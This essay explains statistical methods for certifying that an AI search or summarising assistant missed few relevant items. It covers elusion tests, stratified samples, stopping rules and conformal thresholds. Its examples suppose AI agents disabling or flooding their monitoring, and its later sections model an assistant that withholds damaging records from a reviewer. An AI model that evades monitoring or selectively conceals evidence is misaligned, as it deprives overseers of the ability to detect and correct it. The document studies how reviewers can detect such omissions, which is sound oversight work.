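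These numbers depend on the labelling model's sensitivity to relevant items in the excluded pool. That sensitivity may well be lower than it is elsewhere, because different models tend to miss the same items. If the labelling model recognised none of the relevant items that the assistant missed, every sample would appear to contain none. A person should therefore also label a random sample of the items that the model called irrelevant, which amounts to an elusion test of the labeller.

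The correction applies to missed mass but not to recall, because false alarms among the selected items inflate the number of relevant items the assistant seems to have caught. If half of the 100 relevant labels in the worked example were mistakes, the guaranteed recall would fall from 85.3% to about 73%. A recall certificate from an imperfect labeller therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, or a second person to settle the doubtful labels.

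### Dividing the collection into strata

Auditors often have an idea where the misses are, which a plain random sample doesn't use. They can instead divide the excluded pool into groups, or strata, by the assistant's score, by date or by data store, and sample some more heavily than others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a limit for each stratum and average the limits, weighting each by its stratum's share of the pool. The error risks for the separate limits must add up to the error risk allowed for the combined limit.

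Suppose 350 of the 70,000 excluded sentences should have been included, and all 350 are among the 7,000 that scored just below the assistant's cut-off. A random sample of 300 excluded sentences has a 22% chance of containing none of them. If the auditors draw 150 of the 300 from those 7,000, that chance falls to about one in 2,000.

But this design gives a worse certificate when it finds no misses. Each stratum has only 150 labels and half of the error risk, so its limit is 2.9%, and the combined limit is about 2,000 missed sentences instead of 855. The formula allows for both strata reaching their limits at once. It makes sense to find misses and improve the selection with a stratified sample first, then certify the final version with a plain sample. Strata are still worth using where someone needs a separate guarantee for each data store or team.

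Legal reviewers also use strata to catch human mistakes as well as the software's. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 of the documents identified for production, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reviewer then labels all 2,400 in shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from, because people who know they are reading rejected documents tend to judge them differently.

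A hypothetical case from ACEDS shows how much the extra strata can change the answer:

| | Marked relevant by reviewers | Marked not relevant by reviewers | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers' verdicts are correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three columns, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%, and its lower bound at 95% confidence is about 33%.

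The gap can be as wide in practice. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues on a real collection, in which elusion tests estimated recall at 94%, 89%, 67%, 91% and 40%, while stratified samples estimated it at 65%, 69%, 42%, 55% and 24%, respectively. Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had long argued for stratified samples. The ACEDS writer, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that judges in litigation over Uber and over insulin prices rejected proposals to rely on elusion tests alone and ordered samples from all three groups.

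Sampling the whole corpus without strata also catches human mistakes, but it is less efficient when the assistant selects a large share of the items. In the worked example, certifying that at most 853 sentences were missed takes 300 clean labels from the excluded pool and 431 from the whole corpus, because 30% of the whole-corpus labels fall on selected sentences. In the transcript example, the excluded pool is 97% of the corpus, so sampling the whole corpus takes only slightly more labels.

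The precision of a recall estimate from a whole-corpus sample depends on how many relevant items the sample contains, which auditors often misjudge. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticises vendors who specify samples by their margin of error and imply that the same margin applies to recall. A sample of about 2,400 documents measures the prevalence of relevant documents in a collection to within two percentage points. But if 2% of the collection is relevant, the sample will contain about 48 relevant documents, and a recall of 70% estimated from them has a margin of error of about 13 points. The human team's 64% in the opioid-document study was uncertain for the same reason.

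Whatever the sampling design, someone should read the relevant items in a sample as well as count them. Grossman and Cormack warn that most relevant documents in a typical case are similar and only marginally important, while a few unusual ones may matter a great deal. If a sample included two missed transcripts of agents disabling their monitoring, both from the same contractor, the reviewer would have good reason to search all of that contractor's records before drawing another sample.

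## Choosing a cut-off and deciding when to stop

A random sample of the excluded pool can certify a selection that is already fixed. But many assistants rank the whole corpus instead of selecting from it, and the reviewer reads from the top until they decide to stop. In technology-assisted review, the system usually learns from each verdict and re-ranks the remaining items. Every relevant item below the stopping point becomes an omission, so the reviewer needs a good stopping rule.

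### Why stopping at the target falls short

One common rule uses a random sample labeled in advance. As reviewers work down the ranking, the team tracks what share of the sample's relevant items they have reached, and stops as soon as that share equals the target recall. Lewis and colleagues show that this rule stops too early on average.

In their example, every document in the collection is relevant and the target is 50%. Suppose the sample contains 10 documents, so the reviewers stop when they reach the fifth. The 10 documents divide the reading order into 11 stretches of equal average length, and the fifth document comes at the end of the fifth stretch. Average recall at that point is 5/11, or 45%. For a sample of n documents from a collection of N, the formula is

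average recall = 1/2 × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N,

which is below 50% unless the sample is the whole collection.

With 100 sampled documents, the average rises to 49.5%, but the reviewers still fall short of the target about 54% of the time. The estimate is checked repeatedly under this rule, and one that happens to be too high ends the review, while one that is too low only prolongs it. Legal teams have the same problem when they repeat an elusion test until a sample comes back clean.

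Another shortcut is to estimate the total number of relevant items from an initial sample and stop after finding, say, 95% of that number. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) calculates how this would work for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the review misses its target. In 29%, it is so high that reviewers read everything without reaching the number. The rule works in the remaining 23%.

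### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues keep the advance sample but make the reviewers wait longer. Someone outside the review team labels randomly drawn items until the sample contains a planned number, r, of relevant items. The reviewers then read in ranked order and stop when they have reached j of those r items. The team calculates j from the target recall, the confidence it wants and r.

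Suppose the target is a recall of 80%, and all the relevant items are lined up in the order the review would reach them. The review misses the target only if it stops within the first 80% of the line. Each relevant item in the sample is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so it has an 80% chance of being in that part. If the sample has 14 relevant items and the reviewers wait until they have found them all, they stop too early only if all 14 are in the first 80%. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so the reviewers can claim a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Thirteen items would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%.

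With a larger sample, the reviewers don't have to wait for every item. For a target recall t, the chance of stopping too early is the chance that at least j of the r items are in the first part of the line:

sum, for k from j to r, of (r choose k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)^(r − k).

The team uses the smallest j that keeps this sum at or below 5%. For 22 items, j is 21, because the sum is then 0.8²² + 22 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹, or 4.8%. In every row of the next table, the certified recall is 80%, with 95% confidence.

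| Relevant items in the sample | Items to reach before stopping | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 21 | 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 129 | 111 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger sample usually lets the review stop sooner, because the rule needs a smaller safety margin. This can save a lot of reading, since the last relevant items tend to be far apart in the ranking. In simulations on about 161,000 news articles, Lewis and colleagues tested a hard category that covered 3% of the articles. With 14 relevant items in the sample, the worst of 100 simulated reviews required 152,324 document readings, nearly the whole collection. The worst case required the least reading when the sample contained 129 relevant items, even though finding that many at 3% prevalence takes about 4,300 labels.

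A small sample is better when relevant items are very rare and the ranking is good. Only 0.24% of the articles were about Algeria, so reviewers had to label about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one in the sample. All the Algeria articles were in the first 6,400 documents of the ranking, so stopping late added little reviewing. The team should also avoid sizes such as 21, which requires more labels than 14 and makes the review stop later.

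In the collection of 10,000 transcripts with 712 relevant ones, an auditor would need to label about 200 random transcripts to find 14 relevant ones and about 700 to find 50. If only 50 transcripts were relevant, finding 14 would take about 2,700 labels. Incidents that engineers already know about can't replace the random sample, because the ranking would tend to reach them too early. Waiting for all 14 also makes the rule sensitive to labelling errors. If the labeller wrongly marks a harmless transcript as relevant and it ranks near the bottom, the reviewers will have to read almost everything.

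### Testing what remains

The quantile rule samples at the start of a review, while Callaghan and Müller-Hansen sample at the end. Their reviewers read in ranked order until they seem to have found nearly everything, then read the remaining items in random order. After each item, they test whether the results so far are compatible with having missed the target.

Suppose reviewers have read the top 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts, found 380 relevant ones, and want a recall of 95%. Recall would be exactly 95% (380/400) if 20 of the 8,000 unread transcripts were relevant, so it is below the target only if at least 21 are. If 21 are, the without-replacement formula from the example of 100,000 sentences (the hypergeometric distribution) gives the chance that a random sample contains none of them. That chance falls below 5% at 1,063 draws. If none of the 1,063 sampled transcripts is relevant, the reviewers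 can stop, having read 3,063 of the 10,000. If one is relevant, they have found 381, and recall is below 95% only if at least 22 relevant transcripts were unread when the sampling began. To rule that out at the same 5% level, they would need about 1,580 draws in total, with no further finds.

The test saves much less when relevant items are rare. If the top 2,000 had contained 38 relevant transcripts instead of 380, missing three would put recall below 95%. Ruling out three missed transcripts among the other 8,000 takes about 5,050 draws.

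Testing after every draw could in principle cause the same bias as before, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen do not derive a correction for it. But in their simulations of six scenarios, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%.

They also offer a version with no random phase, which treats the latest stretch of ranked reading as if it were a random sample. This is cautious as long as the ranking does at least as well as chance. Unlike random reading, it could fail if the ranking puts the remaining relevant items last, as might happen when agents describe their actions in unfamiliar terms.

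### How often stopping rules miss their target

Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant items. But even if 50 irrelevant transcripts in a row were a true random sample, up to 5.8% of the unread transcripts could still be relevant, or about 465 of 8,000. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) observed in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* that rankings also have plateaus. A system may find nothing relevant for a while and then reach a new group of relevant records.

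Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared rules on 21 datasets from completed reviews, with a target recall of 95%.

| Stopping rule | Simulated reviews that missed the target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test, random reading | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Hypergeometric test, ranked reading | 1.0% | 17% on average |
| Estimated total from an initial sample | 39.7% | most often none |
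| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% on average |

Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) report in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row gave a recall of 53% or less in the worst 5% of simulations. They argue that a safe stopping rule must let the user set a target recall, give a confidence level for having reached it, and have no setting that depends on knowing the outcome. Stopping after 50 fails the last condition because nobody knows in advance whether 50 is enough.

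Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, looked for a better number in 35,000 simulations with ASReview, a popular screening tool. The run length needed to find every relevant study averaged 2% of the records in one dataset and 31% in another, so no single number was both safe and efficient. Estimating the total number of relevant studies in advance gave the right number in only 2% of simulations. Stopping at the estimate missed at least one study in 58%, and in the other 40% the estimate was too high to reach. Finding every relevant study is a stricter standard than 95% recall, but many reviewers probably assume they are meeting it.

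Repke and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 15 methods on 81 datasets. Only the hypergeometric test reliably met its target, and it stopped later than necessary. Müller-Hansen helped develop that test and also co-wrote the comparison, though the team published its code. The team left out datasets with fewer than 1,000 records or with less than 1% relevant, so the results don't cover the rarest items.

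Another method, QuantCI, needs no random sample. It estimates recall by adding up the ranking model's predicted probabilities of relevance for the items already read and dividing by the total for all items. It stops when the lower end of a confidence interval around this estimate reaches the target. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) introduced QuantCI and compared it with other rules in 450 simulated reviews. At a target of 90%, the ranked version of the hypergeometric test came closest to the intended recall but took 17 times the minimum reviewing effort, against about three times for QuantCI. However, if the model gives low probabilities to the relevant items that remain, QuantCI's estimate of recall is too high. In Repke and colleagues' tests, it sometimes stopped too early and in about half of the simulations never stopped.

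Published reviews often don't disclose their stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a 2025 survey, found 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of them did not say when screening stopped. Other reviews rely on their software's own estimate of recall. The 2026 *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe* continued screening until a tool called SWIFT-Active Screener estimated recall at 95%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen had earlier criticised that tool's method for giving no measure of its uncertainty.

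Better stopping rules are becoming easier to use. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser-based screening tool that offers both the hypergeometric test and a rule that stops after a run of irrelevant records. PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, provides free software for the test, although only its original setting has been validated.

### Setting a score threshold in advance

Some assistants handle a steady stream of requests and return every item that scores above a fixed threshold, so nobody reads down a ranking. Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate (one minus recall) is no higher than a chosen level α. It requires n past requests for which somebody has identified all the relevant items. For each candidate threshold, the team calculates the miss rate L on every one of these calibration requests.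 As *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) sets out the method, a threshold is acceptable if

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the assistant misses everything on the next request. The team picks the highest acceptable threshold, which returns the fewest items. Suppose the team has 19 calibration requests and wants an expected miss rate of at most 10%.

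| Score threshold | Sum of the 19 miss rates | Ordinary average | Average with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.5% |

The ordinary average would allow a threshold of 0.5, but conformal risk control requires 0.4. The correction shrinks as n grows. Because of the correction, a 10% limit requires at least nine calibration requests and a 1% limit at least 99, even if calibration finds no errors.

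The formula works only if lowering the threshold never increases the miss rate, and only for one adjustable setting. *CARE* (2026), which applies these ideas to medical summaries, uses the formula to limit invented content. Its control for omissions has two settings, so it needs a different procedure that tests combinations of them in a fixed order.

The guarantee is also weaker than a recall certificate, because it covers only the average over many requests. An assistant that finds everything for nine requests and nothing for the tenth has an average miss rate of 10%. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who needs to know whether one particular search was complete.

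The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration requests and the next request were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one unchanging stream of requests meet this condition. But suppose half the calibration requests concern routine software errors, with a miss rate of 2%, and half concern deception, with a miss rate of 18%, for an average of 10%. If the company then investigates only deception, the miss rate will be 18%, even with the same threshold.

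A new model also breaks exchangeability, because a score of 0.4 from it may not mean what it did from the old model. The team can rescore the old calibration requests with the new model and choose a new threshold, but a new topic needs newly labelled requests. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) develops methods for data whose mix of subgroups changes, and applies them to meeting a recall target when detecting a language model's false answers. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) warns that a shift between calibration and later data "tends to break all guarantees."

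Calibration requires a complete list of relevant items for each request. If the list comes from an earlier search, the calculated miss rate leaves out every relevant item the search missed.

Most of the recent applications are in retrieval. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) uses a related conformal method to filter text snippets before a language model uses them to write an answer. The method removed 25% to 55% of the snippets while meeting its targets for keeping relevant ones. However, it cannot restore a snippet that the search never returned. *ConRAD* (2026) lets users set a recall target for queries to an incomplete database, and recall met the target in every setting tested.

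*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets separate limits for evidence that supports a claim and evidence that refutes it. With a 5% error risk on each side, both guarantees hold together at least 90% of the time. Separate limits would help in the earlier children's drug example, where an assistant could meet a single limit on all the evidence and still miss the one report of the withdrawal.

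### Stopping when the answer is settled

All these rules aim to find a set share of the relevant items, but a review may reach the right conclusion long before it finds 95% of them. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for a decision. Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, such as whether a test detects more than 75% of cases. Their better rule recalculates the pooled estimate after each relevant study and stops once the estimate's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above or below the threshold.

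For the share of cases detected, the rule found 42% of the relevant studies, and these led to the same conclusion as the full evidence for 92.6% of the questions. For false positives, it found 31% of the studies, and the conclusions matched for 97% of the questions. Stopping at 70% recall, which is possible only in a simulation, gave matching conclusions about detection for only 88.9% of the questions. So reaching a recall target does not guarantee the same conclusion as the full evidence either.

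But an older heuristic, the "knee" rule, did better on detection. It stops when the rate of new finds drops sharply, and it agreed with the full evidence for 98.1% of the questions. Both rules left about 74% of the documents unread. The confidence-based rule had a clearer advantage on false positives, leaving 85% unread compared with 75% for the knee rule, although it agreed with the full evidence slightly less often.

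*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) also takes the cost of reading into account. The reviewer continues only if

chance that the next document is decisive × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it.

Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 20% chance that an earlier patent defeats an application, and that a correct decision is worth $10,000 more than a wrong one. Without further reading, the searcher would assume no such patent exists, so knowing the truth is worth 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. If the next document has a one in 1,000 chance of settling the question, reading it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2. At $5 a document the searcher should stop, even though there is still a 20% chance of a wrong decision.

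The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated patent applications, half of which had an earlier patent that defeated them. In the setting that required the strongest evidence before rejecting an application, the simplest version of their rule read an average of 3.4 documents and made the right decision for 89.1% of applications. The quantile rule read 2,148 and was right every time. The researchers had tuned the quantile rule to balance accuracy against the number of documents read, so this did not test how well it certifies high recall.

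The rule was 89% accurate overall, but it passed about 22% of the applications that should have failed. In this setting, it rejected an application only after finding a defeating patent, so it never rejected a valid one. All of its errors, about 109, were therefore among the 500 invalid applications.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Reading a fixed 100 documents per application raised accuracy to 95.8%, but it required about 1,440 extra documents for each wrong decision avoided, or 120 hours at five minutes a document. That might be too much for a minor patent, but a company would probably spend that long to avoid clearing an AI agent that had disabled its monitoring. The quantile rule required about 19,700 documents, or some 1,600 hours, for each error avoided.

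A more serious objection is that these rules use what has already been read to estimate what is still unread. The patent rule estimates the chance that the next document is decisive from its ranking score. If the decisive patent uses unusual wording, as in the experiment with the business students, it will be far down the list and the search will stop before reaching it. A pooled estimate can likewise look settled when the one study that reports a serious harm in children is still unread. Fletcher and Stevenson acknowledge that their confidence-based rules may work poorly when there are few studies or the disease is rare, and they tested only questions with at least five usable studies.

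As a partial remedy, *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends monitoring several criteria at once, including the main estimate, a minimum number of relevant studies, and any subgroups that matter, and stopping only when all are met. This protects only the subgroups that somebody thought to list. Callaghan and colleagues add that reviewers who stop because of cost should still report how stopping may have affected recall.

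For a yes-or-no question, such as whether any agent has disabled its monitoring, only the answer "no" carries this risk. A reviewer who stops without finding a case is assuming that the unread transcripts contain none, and should read a random sample of them to support that answer.

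## Rare items, open-ended searches and assistants that withhold

A company that wants to say "no agent has ever disabled its monitoring" needs a random sample of the transcripts nobody read. The required sample size depends on how literally people will take the statement. Suppose an assistant leaves 10 million transcripts unselected, and the company wants to certify that fewer than 10 of them are relevant.

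### Certifying that almost nothing was missed

If auditors sample a share f of the pool at random, each missed transcript escapes the sample with probability 1 − f. The chance that m missed transcripts all escape is at most (1 − f)ᵐ. Setting this equal to the error risk α gives the number of clean labels that rules out m or more misses:

labels = N₀ × (1 − α^(1/m)).

With N₀ at 10 million, m at 10 and α at 5%, the required sample is 2.59 million items. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person.

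Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a lower bound for any valid audit, which shows that a better design could save little. The last column of the table assumes an audit that passes a pool with no relevant transcripts at least 95% of the time.

| Claim about the 10 million | Clean labels needed with a simple random sample | Fewest labels any valid audit could average |
|---|---|---|
| None missed | 9,500,000 | 9,000,000 |
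| Fewer than 10 missed | 2,590,000 | 900,000 |
| Fewer than 100 missed | 295,000 | 90,000 |
| Fewer than 1,000 missed | 29,900 | 9,000 |
| Fewer than 10,000 missed | 3,000 | 900 |

Stating the claim as recall doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Even if the company knew that 20 relevant transcripts existed, showing that the assistant had caught more than half of them would mean ruling out 10 or more misses, which takes the same 2.59 million labels.

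A language model could read all 10 million transcripts, but its misses may not be independent. If they were, a model with at least a 26% chance of flagging each relevant transcript would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of ten relevant transcripts (0.74¹⁰). But ten very rare transcripts may well come from the same agent doing the same unfamiliar thing, and a model that fails to recognise one of them will probably fail to recognise the other nine. People would also have to check every flag, which at a false-alarm rate of 1% means 100,000 transcripts.

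### Claiming less, or looking where it matters

The easiest remedy is to make a coarser claim. About 30,000 clean labels are enough to show that the assistant missed fewer than 1,000 transcripts, or one in 10,000. That may satisfy someone who wants to know how often a model misbehaves, but it doesn't help someone who has to report every incident to a regulator.

Auditors can also weight misses by severity. They can't know how serious a transcript is before reading it, but they often know how much harm the agent could have done. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million transcripts come from agents with permission to change monitoring settings. The company counts a missed incident among these as 100 units of harm and one anywhere else as one unit. It can label 30,000 transcripts.

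| Where the 30,000 labels go | Most incidents missed | Most harm missed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the whole pool | 997 | 99,700 units |
| 15,000 on the high-permission transcripts, 15,000 on the rest | about 2,450 | about 4,600 units |

Both rows assume that the labels find no incidents, and both use 95% confidence overall. Splitting the labels raises the limit on the number of missed incidents, as stratifying usually does when a sample contains none. But it cuts the limit on harm by a factor of more than 20, because at most 22 of the missed incidents can be serious, whereas all 997 could be with the even spread.

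The second row depends on the figure of 100 units, which the company chose itself. If an agent without the permission found another way to do serious damage, the harm limit would be wrong even though the sampling was sound. If the permissions make an incident impossible outside the 100,000, the auditors can ignore the rest of the pool, and certifying fewer than 10 misses takes about 26,000 labels.

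Auditors can also test the assistant on altered copies of relevant items, such as paraphrases or versions with scanning errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a certificate for this too. The auditors fix the method of alteration in advance, apply it to a random set of relevant items, and count the items for which the assistant excludes at least one altered copy. If this happens for none of 59 items, the true rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The certificate covers only the alterations declared in advance. It also requires relevant items drawn at random, and if one transcript in 100,000 is relevant, finding 59 that way takes about 5.9 million labels. A handful of known incidents can't support a certificate, but testing altered copies of them can still show that an assistant is brittle.

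### When there is no list to sample from

All of this arithmetic requires N₀, the size of the excluded pool. Nobody knows N₀ for a search of the open web, and it isn't obvious what to count for a written report.

Williams used this point in July 2026 to argue that recall statistics do not apply to legal documents written by AI. Recall is measured against a fixed set of items, which document review has and a generated brief lacks. An assessment of one brief also doesn't carry over to the next. As an example of an omission, Williams cites what one New York judge called "jurisdictional slippage," in which AI-generated filings overlook the decisions of the appeals court that binds the judge.

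One response is to create the missing list by fixing a snapshot of the sources. A law firm could decide that its brief should reflect every relevant decision in a particular database on 1 July. Recall would then be the share of those decisions that the brief reflects. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari take this approach to passages retrieved for a language model, and their certificates work as long as the relevance of each passage to each question is a fixed fact that someone can check.

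The snapshot makes recall well defined, but recall often still can't be measured. Suppose the database holds six million decisions and three of them control the case. Just ruling out that all three are missing would take about 3.8 million clean labels. The firm would do better to shrink the list, for example to the 4,000 lease decisions by the court that binds the judge, and have a model or a junior lawyer review all of them. That would catch the slippage in Williams's example, but it would miss a controlling decision on a point the firm had filed under another subject.

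For a web search, the closest equivalent to a snapshot is a saved copy of every page that the agent's queries returned. If an agent retrieved 40,000 pages and cited 60, an auditor can sample the other 39,940 to estimate what the agent discarded by mistake, but the sample can't include pages that no query returned. A snapshot also becomes outdated. Williams notes that a legislature may amend a statute or a court may overrule a case, and an unchanged tool will then give stale answers.

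The other reply is to list the facts in the source and check the report against the list. A model can write the list, but the check will miss any omitted fact that the list also lacks, and these gaps are worse when the source has no fixed set of candidates. Chen and colleagues showed models all the candidate words, so the models only had to pick out the right ones. With an open set, models must also generate the candidates, most of which are wrong. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the facts that belong on the list and 5% of those that don't. Its list will be 95% correct if half the candidates belong, but less than 2% correct if only one in 1,000 does.

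Measured recall also depends on how someone divides the source into facts. Suppose a source describes four incidents and a summary leaves one out. If each incident counts as one fact, the summary's recall is 75%. If the list of facts instead has five details for each reported incident and one line for the missing one, recall is 15 out of 16, or 94%.

Sampling the source avoids both problems when the source is a closed collection. Suppose an assistant has summarised 10,000 transcripts. An auditor draws 300 at random, reads them without looking at the summary, and marks 40 as containing an incident that the summary should mention. The auditor then checks the summary, which covers 34 of the 40. Estimated recall is 85%, with an exact 95% lower confidence bound of 72%. No model had to write a complete list, and each transcript counts once however many details it contains. The method can't detect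 an omission that is visible only when transcripts are read together, such as ten agents each taking one harmless-looking step of a joint plan.

Williams's argument therefore holds for a single brief but not for a summary of a closed collection. Statistics can also bound a tool's omission rate across many briefs. A firm could give its tool 59 recently decided disputes, hide the courts' opinions, and check whether each draft cites the decision on which the court relied. If every draft does, the firm can be 95% confident that the tool omits such a decision in at most 5% of similar disputes. Williams calls for published failure rates of this kind for each type of legal task, and warns that they hold only for matters that resemble the test in task, scale and type of document. A model update can also make them obsolete. A lawyer can use these rates to decide how carefully to check a draft, but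 they can't show that a particular draft is complete.

### When the definition of relevance changes

Reviewers often learn what they are looking for as they read. A safety reviewer may start by looking for agents that turn off their monitoring, then find one that filled its log with so many routine messages that nobody could read it, and decide that this counts too.

Every certificate described so far depends on a fixed definition of relevance. If 300 sampled transcripts contained no case of disabled monitoring, the 1% limit on elusion applies only to disabled monitoring. If the definition is broadened to include flooded logs, someone has to read the 300 transcripts again. If six of them contain flooded logs, the limit for the broader definition is 3.9%.

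Auditors can reread the old sample under the new definition if the change came from outside the sample, for example from the candidate set, because the 300 items are still a random draw with respect to that definition. If the sample prompted the change, they need a new sample, as they do after any change to the assistant based on the sample. Otherwise, a reviewer could find two misses and decide that such cases were never relevant, which would remove them from the count without changing what the assistant missed.

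Planning for the change takes less work. The auditors can write down several definitions in advance, from narrow to broad, and label each sampled transcript against all of them. With four definitions and a quarter of the error risk for each, 300 clean labels limit elusion to 1.45% for all four at once, instead of 1% for a single definition. The reviewers can choose among the four later, whatever they have read in the meantime. Notes on why each transcript passed or failed also make a later rereading much faster.

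### What silence reveals

The cases so far involve an assistant that misses things by accident. An assistant might also find something relevant and leave it out because it has a stake in the reviewer's conclusion. Economists studied this problem in salesmen in 1981 and reached a surprisingly optimistic answer.

The economist Sanford Grossman (not the co-author of the work on document review) asked in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) whether the law must force sellers to disclose what they know, or whether a ban on lying is enough. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may say nothing or say "at least" some number, but may not lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six," the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a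 seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, every seller with any apples does best by stating the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but falsify none:

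1. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would.
2. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the buyer's opinion can't be too high in some cases unless it is too low in others.
3. Step 1 rules out the cases where it is too low, so it is never too high either, and the report conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

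If this held for AI assistants, reviewers could treat every gap as bad news, and an assistant would gain nothing by withholding. But the buyer has to know that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that his model assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but did not explore it. Grossman's buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples.

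A reviewer usually doesn't know what an assistant has found. Suppose an archive contains a record for each of 1,000 agents showing whether that agent tampered with its monitoring, and 100 of them did. The assistant chooses which records to show so that the agents look good. It can withhold a record but can't forge one. If the reviewer knows that the assistant has opened every record, the reviewer can infer that any agent whose record is missing tampered, because the assistant would have shown a clean record.

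Now suppose the assistant opens only half the records, and the reviewer doesn't know which. It reports nothing about the 500 agents whose records it never opened, 50 of whom tampered. Of the other 500 records, it shows the 450 clean ones and withholds the 50 that show tampering. The reviewer therefore sees no record for 550 agents, 100 of whom tampered. Because the reviewer can't tell withheld records from unopened ones, the assistant's silence about an agent raises the chance that the agent tampered only from 10% to 18%. If the assistant had opened every record, its silence would have raised that chance to 100%.

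If separate software logs the files the assistant opens, the reviewer can recover most of the lost information. The assistant's silence about a file it opened is then suspicious, and the reviewer can open the files it didn't. The reviewer must also know which conclusion the assistant favours. A buyer can assume the worst about what a salesman leaves out because the salesman clearly wants to sell, but a reviewer who doesn't know the assistant's preference can't tell what the worst would be.

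Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only k pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer infers that the others are no better than the worst of these. On this theory, a vendor asked for 300 transcripts as evidence of its model's good behaviour would send the best 300. The reviewer would learn that the rest are no better than the worst one sent, but not how bad they are.

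Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as predicted, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, because they usually aren't told what they missed.

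### Rewarding an opponent for exposing omissions

In his paper, Milgrom also asked how well an adversarial system, such as a courtroom, informs the person who has to decide. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed an adversarial system for AI called debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model.

Debate gives each side a reason to produce what the other left out. In the earlier example of the children's drug, a model arguing that the drug is approved would quote the two approvals and omit the later withdrawal. Its opponent wins by producing the withdrawal. The judge then has to read the document and check that it is genuine, but no longer has to notice that something is missing. For a search of transcripts, a company could train the opponent by rewarding it for each relevant transcript that the assistant left out.

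*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs each debater to identify sources that counter the opponent's claims and to attach a web address to the evidence it highlights, because the judge "may have limited access to evidence." Debaters score points for countering the opponent and lose them for unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Most people who use an AI assistant are in roughly the judge's position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments with human and AI judges have found consultancy less accurate than debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the human experiments, by Michael and colleagues in 2023, many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because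 the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. This is the best evidence that an opposing debater helps against withholding in particular.

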